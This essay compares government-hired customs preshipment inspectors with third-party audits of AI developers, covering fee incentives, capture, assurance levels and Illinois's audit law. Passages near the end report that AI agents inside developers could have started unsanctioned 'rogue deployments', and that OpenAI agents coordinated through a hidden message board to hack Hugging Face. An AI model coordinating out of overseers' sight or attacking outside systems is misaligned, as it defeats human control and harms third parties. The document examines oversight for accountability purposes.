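# Lessons from outsourced customs inspection for third-party AI auditing

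## How governments came to hire private customs inspectors

In preshipment inspection, a private company checks goods in the exporting country on behalf of the importing country's government. The company examines a shipment's price, quantity, quality or tariff class (the legal category that sets its tax rate) and reports to its client government. Zaire became the first client in the 1960s and used the service to stop money from leaving the country. From 1985, dozens of governments hired the same few companies, most of them European, to help recover taxes that their own customs services were losing. Outside bodies are now starting to check the companies that build AI models, and the customs programmes provide a long record of what happens when a public authority depends on a commercial inspector.

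### How a customs service loses money

Import duty is a tax on goods entering a country. Customs officers usually calculate it as a percentage of the goods' value, and the percentage depends on the goods' tariff class. If a shipment is worth $100,000 and its class is taxed at 20 percent, the importer owes $20,000. If the importer submits a false invoice for $60,000, the bill falls to $12,000. If the papers also put the goods in a class taxed at 10 percent, it falls to $6,000. Declaring a price below the true one to pay less duty is called underinvoicing. The importer can get a false invoice from a cooperative supplier or forge one.

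In 1990, import duties supplied on average 23 percent of central government revenue in the developing world, according to *Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008), the main statistical study of preshipment inspection. Governments lost some of their duty revenue because their customs services were weak. A small country's customs service had little way of knowing what a pump or a truck sold for at a foreign factory, and many ports lacked the storage space, staff and transport to inspect goods as fast as they arrived.

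Corruption made matters worse in two ways. An officer could take a bribe to accept a false invoice, so that the officer and the importer shared the money the treasury lost. An officer could also claim to find a discrepancy in an honest importer's papers and hold the goods until the importer paid. Before 1985, importers in Indonesia often paid an estimated two million rupiah per consignment to speed up inspection, according to Rome (1998) in *The Background, Requirements, and Future of the GATT/WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*.

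A finance minister who suspected all this had trouble proving it, because customs handled so many transactions and each took time to investigate. An outside company's report supplied a second set of figures, and Yang describes several uses for it. The ministry could compare the duty implied by each report with the duty customs had collected, and send investigators after the shipments with the widest gaps. An honest officer could use the report to challenge a false declaration, and an honest importer could show it to a corrupt officer who claimed to have found a discrepancy. In Yang's phrase, the government was "hiring integrity", since a company with contracts all over the world had a reputation to protect. But the reports only helped if somebody in the client government read them and acted on them.

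### One shipment from order to customs desk

Rome describes the usual steps, drawing on a 1995 World Bank study by Patrick Low. A trader who orders machine parts from a factory abroad first completes the import papers and arranges payment, normally through a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the exporter once the exporter hands over certain documents. The trader also notifies the inspection company's local office, which decides whether the programme covers the shipment. Most programmes exempted small consignments, and many also exempted goods such as newspapers, personal effects and fresh produce. If the shipment is covered, the office sends an inspection order to its affiliate in the exporting country.

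The affiliate asks the factory for documents such as a provisional invoice, price lists, freight costs and technical literature. They agree when and where an inspector will look at the goods, usually at the factory or the port of departure. The inspector checks that the goods match the papers in kind, quality and number. Separately, the company verifies the invoice price by comparing it with the prices of identical or similar goods from the same country. If the contract covers customs work, the company also assigns a tariff class. Many programmes required a tamper-resistant seal on the container after the inspection.

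If the company finds the shipment acceptable, it issues a Clean Report of Findings. If it thinks the price is too high, it invites the seller to justify or lower it. A seller who does neither may get a "non-negotiable" report, which the bank will not accept for payment. If the price looks too low, the company leaves the invoice unchanged and writes its own, higher value on the report as the basis for duty.

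Copies of the report go to the exporter, the importer, the importer's bank and the government offices concerned. The exporter needs the report to collect payment. *Preshipment Inspection Programs and Their Effects on U.S. Commerce* (Hamilton, Tuthill and colleagues, 1987), a study for the US International Trade Commission, found that twelve countries required importers to have the report for customs clearance and thirteen did not. The inspection companies maintained that they had no power to stop a shipment, but they could withhold the report, and few exporters would ship goods without a prospect of payment.

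The inspection company has no part in the last step, when the importer presents the papers at the customs desk, pays the duty and takes the goods. Yang notes that in nearly all programmes, customs officers in the importing country still collected the duty. The officers whom the government distrusted therefore went on handling the money, but their superiors now had an independent estimate of the duty owed on each shipment.

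### The central banks' programmes

Inspection companies existed long before governments hired them. SGS (Société Générale de Surveillance) began in Rouen in 1878 by inspecting shipments of French grain, and for most of its history it checked cargoes against contracts for private buyers. Mikuriya (2009), in *The Evolution of Customs Valuation in the Developing World*, traces the first government use of these companies to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Early in 1963, the authorities there noticed that some imports did not match their papers and that others did not exist. Zaire later told trade negotiators in Geneva that shipments had held bricks instead of cloth and barrels of sand instead of oil, according to Raghavan (1990) in *U.S. Wants Curbs on Pre-Shipment Inspections*.

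Importers used these frauds to get money out of the country. Zaire, like many developing countries at the time, controlled access to foreign currency, and an import order was one of the few lawful reasons to obtain it. An importer who ordered bricks at the price of cloth could send the difference abroad. Zaire hired an inspection company to check the quality and quantity of goods before shipment. Its central bank then suspected a subtler fraud, in which only the price was false, and in 1965 the government had the company compare prices as well.

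In this scheme, the invoice overstates the price. Suppose the machine parts are worth $100,000 and the supplier agrees to invoice them at $130,000. The central bank releases $130,000 in foreign currency, and the supplier pays the extra $30,000 into an account that the importer holds abroad. The importer can leave it there, out of the government's reach, or sell the dollars at home on the black market, where they fetch more than the official rate. Economists call moving savings out of a country this way capital flight.

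It also explains why the inspection had to happen before shipment. If officials discovered the fraud when the goods arrived, the bank would already have paid, and they could pursue only the importer. An inspector at the factory could catch it before the money left the country. SGS's *Guide de l'exportateur* also gives 1965 as the date and protecting client countries' foreign currency reserves as the original purpose.

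Other African governments followed, seven of them in the 1970s. Hamilton and colleagues found that by 1986, preshipment inspection of goods from the United States and elsewhere was mandatory in 25 developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In most of these countries the central bank had signed the contract, and nearly all used the inspections to support foreign-exchange controls. Three companies, SGS, Intertek and Bureau Veritas, inspected the American exports. SGS had contracts or licences in 23 of the 25 countries.

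### Indonesia and the turn to duty collection

Indonesia was the exception. In April 1985 its government started a programme, proposed and run by SGS, that was aimed at customs revenue. The programme took import inspection away from a customs department notorious for bribes and delays. It also made SGS responsible for valuing goods for customs purposes, a task that no other country in the 1987 study had given to an inspection company.

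The inspection industry came to distinguish between foreign exchange contracts and customs contracts. Both used the same inspectors and the same comparison of prices, but central banks worried about invoices that were too high, and finance ministries about invoices that were too low. As developing countries relaxed their currency controls in the 1980s and 1990s, importers lost most of their reason to inflate prices but still had good reason to evade duty. Existing clients switched to customs contracts. Zambia had hired inspectors in 1978 to deter capital flight and moved towards customs work after it began to liberalise its economy in 1992. Kenya's central bank awarded a contract in 1988 to protect the country's reserves, and in 1994 the finance ministry awarded the same company a new one that covered duty.

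Sources disagree on dates because they do not all count both kinds of programme. Yang counts only programmes meant to raise duty collections, so he calls Indonesia's 1985 programme the first in the world, although Zaire's began twenty years earlier. He dates Kenya's programme from 1994 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's from 1995, although both countries had earlier used inspectors for currency control. For the same reason, he finds only 13 active programmes in 1990, whereas the trade commission had counted 25 user countries in 1986.

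Many contracts combined the two aims. *Preshipment inspection*, a handbook chapter from the late 1990s, lists 37 countries and territories that used the service. Seventeen had contracts that covered both customs and foreign exchange, fifteen had contracts for customs alone, and only four still had contracts for foreign exchange alone. The remaining one, Iran, wanted only checks of quality and quantity.

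Lenders contributed to the spread of preshipment inspection. *The use of preshipment inspection services (PSIS) in adjustment lending* (Suriyaarachchi, 1987) noted that a draft World Bank rule recommended inspection companies to borrowers that could not monitor their own imports. The Bank also sometimes made inspection a condition of a loan. Yang tested whether such pressure led governments to adopt inspection, using the start of a new International Monetary Fund programme as a proxy, and found no clear relationship. Poorer countries and countries with more corrupt bureaucracies were more likely to adopt it. A new finance minister roughly quadrupled the chance of adoption in the following year, but that estimate rests on only 14 adoptions. A 1994 world trade agreement set rules for preshipment inspection, and the companies presented it to prospective clients as an official endorsement.

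Yang counts 34 countries with active programmes in 1995 and between 35 and 39 in each later year through 2000. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried one. Four firms held most of the contracts: SGS and Cotecna, both of Geneva, Bureau Veritas of Paris, and Inchcape Testing Services of London, later renamed Intertek. SGS remained by far the largest, with more than 130 affiliated companies and a staff of over 30,000. Yang estimates that the firms together earned about $547 million a year from this work in the 1990s, assuming a fee of 1 percent of the value inspected and the inspection of 80 percent of each client's imports.

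The number of traditional preshipment inspection contracts fell from 41 in 2001 to 14 in 2008, while 17 customs agencies bought newer services meant to support their own officers, according to figures from the inspection industry's own federation cited by Mikuriya. Preshipment inspection continues, and Bureau Veritas' *Pre-shipment Inspection* page lists seven client governments, including Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to the World Trade Organization's *Members review customs valuation notifications, launch new work on preshipment inspection* (2026), its members began a new review of the 1994 agreement in November 2026, and the committee's chair asked them to report by February 2027 whether they still use such inspections.

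### Conflict of interest and capture

A government that hires an inspection company because it distrusts its own customs officers also needs a reason to trust the company. The company may have a conflict of interest, which is a financial or other tie that gives a checker a reason to report something other than what it found. The World Bank's *Increasing the effectiveness of preshipment inspection services* (2001) gives two examples. Some countries, mostly in Latin America, let each importer choose an inspection company from an approved list, and an importer who disliked a high valuation could threaten to take the next shipment to a competitor. Other governments considered asking their inspection company to modernise the customs service as well. A company that did this well would end its own inspection contract, which was more profitable than the modernisation work.

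A checker, or the official who hires it, is captured when it serves a private interest instead of the public one. A conflict of interest alone is not capture, because an inspector who has one can still report honestly. The plainest case of capture is a customs officer who passes a false invoice for a share of the savings. Hiring a company does not remove the danger, because the officials who choose the company or receive its reports can also be captured. Yang points out that the senior officials who were supposed to use the reports against corrupt subordinates might be corrupt themselves. The World Bank note describes customs administrations that ran their inspection programmes badly because they had never wanted them, as inspection threatened the illicit income their staff could collect.

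An AI auditor is an outside body that checks the safety and security claims or practices of a company that builds AI models (a developer). Like a customs inspector, it examines things the public cannot see, on behalf of people who will rely on its report, and the party it examines may gain from a favourable answer. The customs programmes provide decades of evidence on how such a checker wins work, reaches its findings and gets somebody to act on them. The main difference is who pays. Client governments paid for most customs inspection, although importers paid in some countries. AI assessors now depend on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may become rubber stamps. Such an auditor is more like an inspector whose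 importers could take their business elsewhere than one working for a finance ministry, so we cannot assume that good results from government-paid inspection would apply to it.

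## Who audits AI developers, who pays them and what the law requires

Preshipment inspection had dozens of government buyers and four large sellers. The AI audit market of December 2026 has few experienced sellers, and hardly anyone is required to buy an audit. Developers mostly bring in outsiders voluntarily, under confidential contracts written new each time. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user does. Developers describe each new model and its tests in a system card, and some system cards did not name the outside testers. Under the first US state law to require an audit, that requirement takes effect in January 2028.

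### Testing, compliance checks and risk judgments

The word "audit" covers at least three jobs, and an assessor who does one of them well has not done the other two.

In a test, the assessor gives a model tasks, such as writing working attack code or helping with a biological weapon, and records what it does. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems these tests uncovered. Test results apply to a particular model in a particular set-up, and may no longer hold if the developer later gives the model new tools or loosens a filter.

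Checking practices against a standard is closer to what accountants do. The auditor takes a written rule, such as a developer's promise to run certain tests before each release, and looks for evidence that staff followed it. Most of the evidence comes from documents and interviews, including release checklists, decision records and accounts of past incidents. A developer can pass with a dangerous model if the rule is weak, or fail with a harmless one if staff broke the rule.

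Judging overall risk means deciding how likely serious harm is from test results, safeguards and the developer's conduct. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In one such judgment, METR (2026) reviewed a section of a risk report in which the developer Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR used non-public material from Anthropic to assess that argument.

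Buck, a LessWrong user who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls testing "fact generation" and risk judgment "evidence analysis". He thinks they need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He also suspects that when the risks are greatest, developers will report most of the relevant facts and outsiders will produce only a small share. The person judging the risk would then be several steps removed from whoever ran the tests. Buck finds it odd that widely cited papers, such as the one by Brundage and colleagues, treat the two jobs as one.

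Brundage and colleagues would join the separate tasks because they worry that an auditor could be right about what it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined. Customers' access to a model may be secure while a thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a poorly guarded server. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists for the separate tasks and take responsibility for the overall conclusion.

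### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, the testing group Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions.

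Their paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor checks directly and how much it takes on trust.

An AAL-1 audit, the lowest level, typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor has black-box access, which means they can send requests to several versions of the model and read the answers, but cannot see its internal workings. They can also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company supplies an organisation chart, written statements about its training processes and a limited set of internal documents. This would be enough to catch a model that readily writes attack code, but not to expose a developer that hid a second model, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. Under auditing standards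 in some other industries, such an engagement would not count as an audit.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and also covers the company's practices. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the scores it uses to pick its next word. The auditor also gets samples of logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor interviews staff from several departments, reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers actually use. The auditor can find carelessness and cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

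At AAL-3, the auditor has white-box access, meaning access to the inner workings of every model, and may examine any system, process or decision. The engagement lasts years, and automated monitoring checks for changes that would invalidate earlier findings. These measures should reveal most concealment. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer may be trying to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect sites without warning, test hardware for tampering and check logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control treaties.

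They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in confidentiality protocols and common methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but called these figures very uncertain.

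By this measure, a customs inspector who looked at the goods in the factory had more direct evidence than an AAL-1 auditor has, although machine parts are much easier to inspect than an AI developer.

### What assessors see and who controls their reports

METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is among its funders. It does, however, use large amounts of free model time from the developers it assesses. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues instead that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should follow the example of larger, established industries.

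An assessor that takes no money from AI developers still depends on them, because it needs their permission to see anything that is not public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and extensive non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to stop.

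The four developers had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit some reports for approval. But each developer could redact or anonymise its non-public information, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of that information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

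An investigation at OpenAI that summer had narrower terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working in supposedly separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's repost (2026) of their report's opening. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose July 7 to 13 as the period to be investigated. The investigators stated that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they marked.

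The table compares these two engagements with government testing and with the audits that large developers must commission starting in 2028 under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who decides that it goes ahead | What the assessor may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | METR's donors, with free model time from developers | Each developer, which could withdraw silently | The strongest internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | METR wrote the report; developers decided which of their non-public facts could appear |
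| METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI | METR, which takes no money from developers | OpenAI, which also set the period | Material on OpenAI's premises, over six days | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could redact it |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Their governments | The developer, voluntarily | The model; in some pilots also its reasoning and internal documents | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
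| Auditor under the Illinois law | The developer | The law requires an annual audit; the developer picks the auditor | All materials reasonably necessary, if need be only on site | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |

The table doesn't include accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues list them as potential providers of frontier audits, along with law firms and companies that test computer security by trying to break in, but specialist research groups and government institutes did most of the 2025 assessments they describe. They also mention a more unusual arrangement in which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems.

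Some assessors avoid the need for permission by using only public information. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and Buck lists CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek among assessments whose conclusions don't depend on company secrets. An assessor who relies on public information must decide how to judge what a developer has not disclosed. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of developers, at first gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said this made the scorecard less credible to them. Buck points out that if an assessor makes a best guess about the missing information instead, any developer that is doing surprisingly badly gains by not disclosing it. Brundage and colleagues prefer the harsher approach and say an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion when a company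 refuses access without good reason, as standards for financial audits provide.

When an auditor reports only a favorable conclusion, based on evidence it cannot share, readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. The finance ministries that hired customs inspectors could at least check the figure they got for each shipment.

### The developers' case for hired assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, published *Third-Party Assessments* in August 2025. The paper gives developers three reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm the developer's own work, to test a model with different methods, and to supply skills or staff the developer lacks.

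An outsider can check a developer's result, such as a finding that a model falls just short of a dangerous ability, by repeating the test with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum acknowledges that repeating tests often reveals real faults, including errors in how the developer ran the test and hidden biases in the scoring. Sometimes slightly rewording a prompt changes the result. A reviewer can also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network, and a biology quiz may measure general knowledge of microbes. Other reviewers examine the reasoning from test results to a release decision for mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

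Assessors who bring their own methods can find risks that the developer's tests were not built to detect. The Forum cites METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo's tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, as examples. Attack testers try to break the safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum also considers outsiders particularly useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise.

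The case is practical, and the faults that the Forum says repeated tests uncover make it persuasive. But developers stay in charge throughout. They choose when to engage an assessor and how deeply, and the Forum wants them to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. The Forum also thinks a sufficiently separate team inside the company could do some of the testing with independent methods. Brundage and colleagues do not regard internal teams as independent enough to give credible assurance, and they want auditors to set their own criteria. They differ from the Forum partly because their purpose is different. The Forum describes how a developer can get useful advice, and it states that its report does not cover AI auditing more broadly or assessments of regulatory compliance. Brundage and colleagues want reports that investors, insurers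 and the public can rely on.

Neither side wants governments to do most of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues argue that public agencies struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models, and that private auditors would prevent any one institution from holding too much power over AI. They propose that governments license or supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

### What the law requires

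Most AI safety laws so far rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires them to commission an independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also counts parts of the European Union's AI Act as disclosure-based.

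The EU Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulated attack, but does not require them to hire an outsider to do so. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such models. They may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The commitment covers testing, and the developer still makes the overall judgment of risk. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed in November 2026, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing only "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported.

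Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the duties concerning safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The first auditors will therefore check frameworks that have only just become compulsory under Illinois law.

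The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's or user's control.

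Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks and disclosure. The audit compares the developer's practices with a standard that the developer largely writes itself, because the Act lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the developer to set the danger thresholds and choose the safeguards. The auditor does not have to test a model or say how dangerous it is. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor may have to look at the evidence behind such statements to check them.

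The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its own premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

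Customs inspectors sent their findings to the client government. In Illinois, an AI auditor's report goes first to the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

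A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. But cost should not be a serious obstacle, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins to apply. A developer can also comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document designated by the state agency, but only if the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

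The Illinois General Assembly barred auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and prohibited fees that depend on the audit's result. It required auditors to have demonstrated competence and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although Brundage and colleagues had found that standards for assessing frontier AI were still at an early stage. It created no body to license auditors or inspect their work. The developer chooses and pays its own auditor and may hire a different one the following year.

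## Who pays the inspector, and what payment does to findings

An inspector paid by a government that stands to gain from a strict report seems more likely to be honest than an auditor whom a developer hires and can replace. But the customs contracts gave inspectors their own reasons to skew their findings in one direction or another, and some governments did not pay their bills. The best evidence on what happens when the assessed party pays comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

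### What the fee rewarded

Inspection companies typically charged about 1 percent of the value of the imports they inspected, with a minimum of around $250 a shipment, according to Yang. The client government paid in most programmes, and importers paid in some. Yang estimates that the fees averaged 1.3 percent of client governments' tax revenue between 1990 and 2000. *Contrats Incitatifs et Réforme des Douanes dans les PED* (Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi, 2009), an economic analysis of how to design these contracts, puts the usual rate at 0.5 to 0.8 percent, also with a minimum charge.

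The contracts applied the percentage to different values. Two of them are on record because SGS later brought claims against its clients at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears disputes between foreign investors and states. ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* describes a 1991 contract with the Philippines, under which SGS earned 0.6 percent of the value declared on the exporter's final invoice, with a minimum of $225 for most shipments. ICSID's *Award* (2012) describes a 1996 contract with Paraguay, under which SGS earned 1.3 percent of the value shown in its own inspection certificate, or in the discrepancy report it wrote when it disagreed with the importer's papers, with a minimum of $280. Dequiedt and colleagues describe a fee on the value that the company certifies, as in Paraguay, as the general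 practice.

Whether the fee is based on the declared or the verified value matters when an invoice is false. Suppose an importer declares $100,000 worth of machine parts at $60,000, and the inspection company's fee is 1 percent. If the fee applies to the declared value, the company earns $600 whether or not it catches the fraud, and must cover the cost of catching it from that $600. If the fee applies to the verified value, the company earns $1,000 for reporting the correct value, but would earn $1,200 for reporting $120,000. A fee on the verified value therefore gives the company a financial incentive to find underinvoicing, but also to report underinvoicing that didn't happen.

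Dequiedt and colleagues see some use in this bias towards high values. A corrupt customs officer wants low values, so the officer and the company have opposite interests and less reason to collude. They warn that a fee unrelated to value might be fairer but could make collusion easier. Their argument works for customs contracts, but under a foreign exchange contract, a percentage of the verified value would reward the company for letting inflated invoices through. If an importer invoiced the same parts at $130,000, the company would earn $1,300 by accepting the price and $1,000 by correcting it.

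These sums are small compared with what the importer has at stake. With a duty of 20 percent, the false $60,000 invoice saves the importer $8,000, while exposing it earns the inspection company at most an extra $400. That $400 also goes to the company, whereas a bribe from the importer would go to the inspector. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal on Further Proceedings* mentions a 2003 press report that SGS agents in China had deliberately understated the value of goods, costing the Philippines an estimated $100 million and SGS itself an estimated $13 million. SGS denied the allegation when the Philippines raised it. The tribunal refused to treat the press report as proof and noted that the Philippines had never gone to its own courts over it. If the story were true, the agents would have acted against their employer's financial interest as well as the client's.

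SGS received a flat minimum fee, rather than a percentage of the value it reported, on shipments worth less than about $21,500 in Paraguay or $37,500 in the Philippines, so the reported value of these small shipments did not affect its fee.

### Paying the company and choosing it

An importer who paid for an inspection did not necessarily have influence over the inspector. In many countries the government gave one company a monopoly, and the importer paid its fee much as it paid the duty. Industry figures from January 2009, reproduced by Dequiedt and colleagues, list fourteen countries with traditional programmes, and traders chose the company in only two, Angola and Uzbekistan. In Mali, the national employers' council, which represents businesses, signed the inspection contract for 2007 to 2010. Dequiedt and colleagues think that a programme started by the importers' own representatives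 cannot be justified on efficiency grounds.

The table sets out the bias each arrangement invites. These are predictions from the incentives, and an honest company could resist all of them.

| Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the arrangement invites |
|---|---|---|
| Government, on the verified value | Government | Values that are too high, including inflated invoices under a foreign exchange contract |
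| Government, on the declared value | Government | Many inspections with little work on each; no direct reward for correcting a value |
| Importer | Government | The same biases as when the government pays, with the importer bearing the cost |
| Importer | Importer | Low values for duty and quick approval |
| Developer | Developer | Favourable findings and a narrow audit |

Payment by the government protects an inspection company from pressure by importers, but the company then depends on the government to renew its contract. It therefore has a further reason to report many corrections, because they make the programme look worthwhile. It would also want to avoid findings that embarrass the officials who decide on renewal.

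### Other customers and other services

The inspection companies kept working for private traders after governments hired them. SGS could therefore be paid by an exporter for one shipment and check that exporter's price for a government on the next. If SGS told the exporter to lower a price, it risked annoying a customer whose commercial work might be worth more than the government's fee.

Bank estimates reproduced by Dequiedt and colleagues put government contracts, including inspection, at about 5 percent of SGS's revenue, 7 percent of Intertek's, 8 percent of Bureau Veritas's and 90 percent of Cotecna's. The first three companies therefore had a motive to go easy on commercial customers, though the figures don't show that any of them did. These companies also had a reason to inspect honestly. A scandal over one country's imports could have made buyers elsewhere distrust SGS's certificates,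 which would have put the other 95 percent of its revenue at risk. Cotecna had few commercial customers to please, but losing one or two government contracts would have hurt it far more than the others.

The companies also sold or gave other services to the governments themselves. The Philippine contract required SGS to provide free training, customs equipment and consultants. In December 1994, in return for a three-year extension, SGS agreed to an "Exit Program" that was supposed to prepare Philippine customs to value goods and identify risky shipments on its own by March 1998. The program required SGS to help end a contract under which it billed about $680 million in eight years. The government extended the contract twice more, to March 2000.

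The extensions do not prove that SGS stalled. The tribunal thought the contract ended mainly because the Philippines was adopting new international valuation rules. It had no evidence of general dissatisfaction with SGS's work. But Mikuriya, who studied the Philippines, Kenya, Bangladesh and Togo, found little sign that inspection companies had passed on their skills to customs services, and concluded that the companies had no interest in doing so.

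An AI auditor that also sold testing or security advice to developers would face a more severe form of the commercial conflict. Few companies build frontier models, so the same ones would be its customers for both services.

### Governments that did not pay

The Philippine government paid SGS regularly until 1998 from a letter of credit for 7.5 million Swiss francs, which it had to keep topped up. That amount was less than an average month's billing. Payment problems began after a change of administration that year. SGS continued inspecting until March 2000, when its unpaid bills totaled about 202 million francs, or $140 million.

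The government accepted most of the debt. A joint review by SGS and Philippine customs found in October 2001 that 192 million francs was payable. The finance secretary wrote that there was no reason to reject the finding but that money was tight. In January 2002 the government sent SGS a million pesos, just under $20,000, as a token of good faith. SGS filed its claim that April. In 2004 the tribunal accepted jurisdiction but suspended the case, because the contract left disputes over the amount to Philippine courts. State auditors then checked data on more than 1.5 million transactions and put the unpaid bills at 171 million francs. After a hearing in December 2007, ICSID provisionally concluded that no real dispute about this figure remained. UNCTAD's *SGS v. Philippines*, an entry in a United Nations database of investment disputes, records a settlement in April 2008 but gives no amount.

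Paraguay was a worse client. Over three years SGS carried out about 100,000 inspections there and sent 35 monthly invoices, but the finance ministry paid only ten. The 25 unpaid invoices came to $39 million. Paraguay's congress had allocated nothing for the fees in 1997, which the finance minister called an oversight, according to SGS's local manager. The ministry promised to put the money in the next budget, and in July 1998 it acknowledged a debt of about $24 million.

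In the meantime, SGS made concessions. It cut its minimum fee from $280 to $200 and reduced its rate for oil products from 1.3 to 0.8 percent for the first eight months of 1997. From September 1997 it stopped inspecting oil products. The arrears therefore changed what SGS inspected. The case was about debts and offers little evidence on whether they also changed the values SGS reported, though SGS had an obvious reason not to embarrass a ministry that owed it $24 million.

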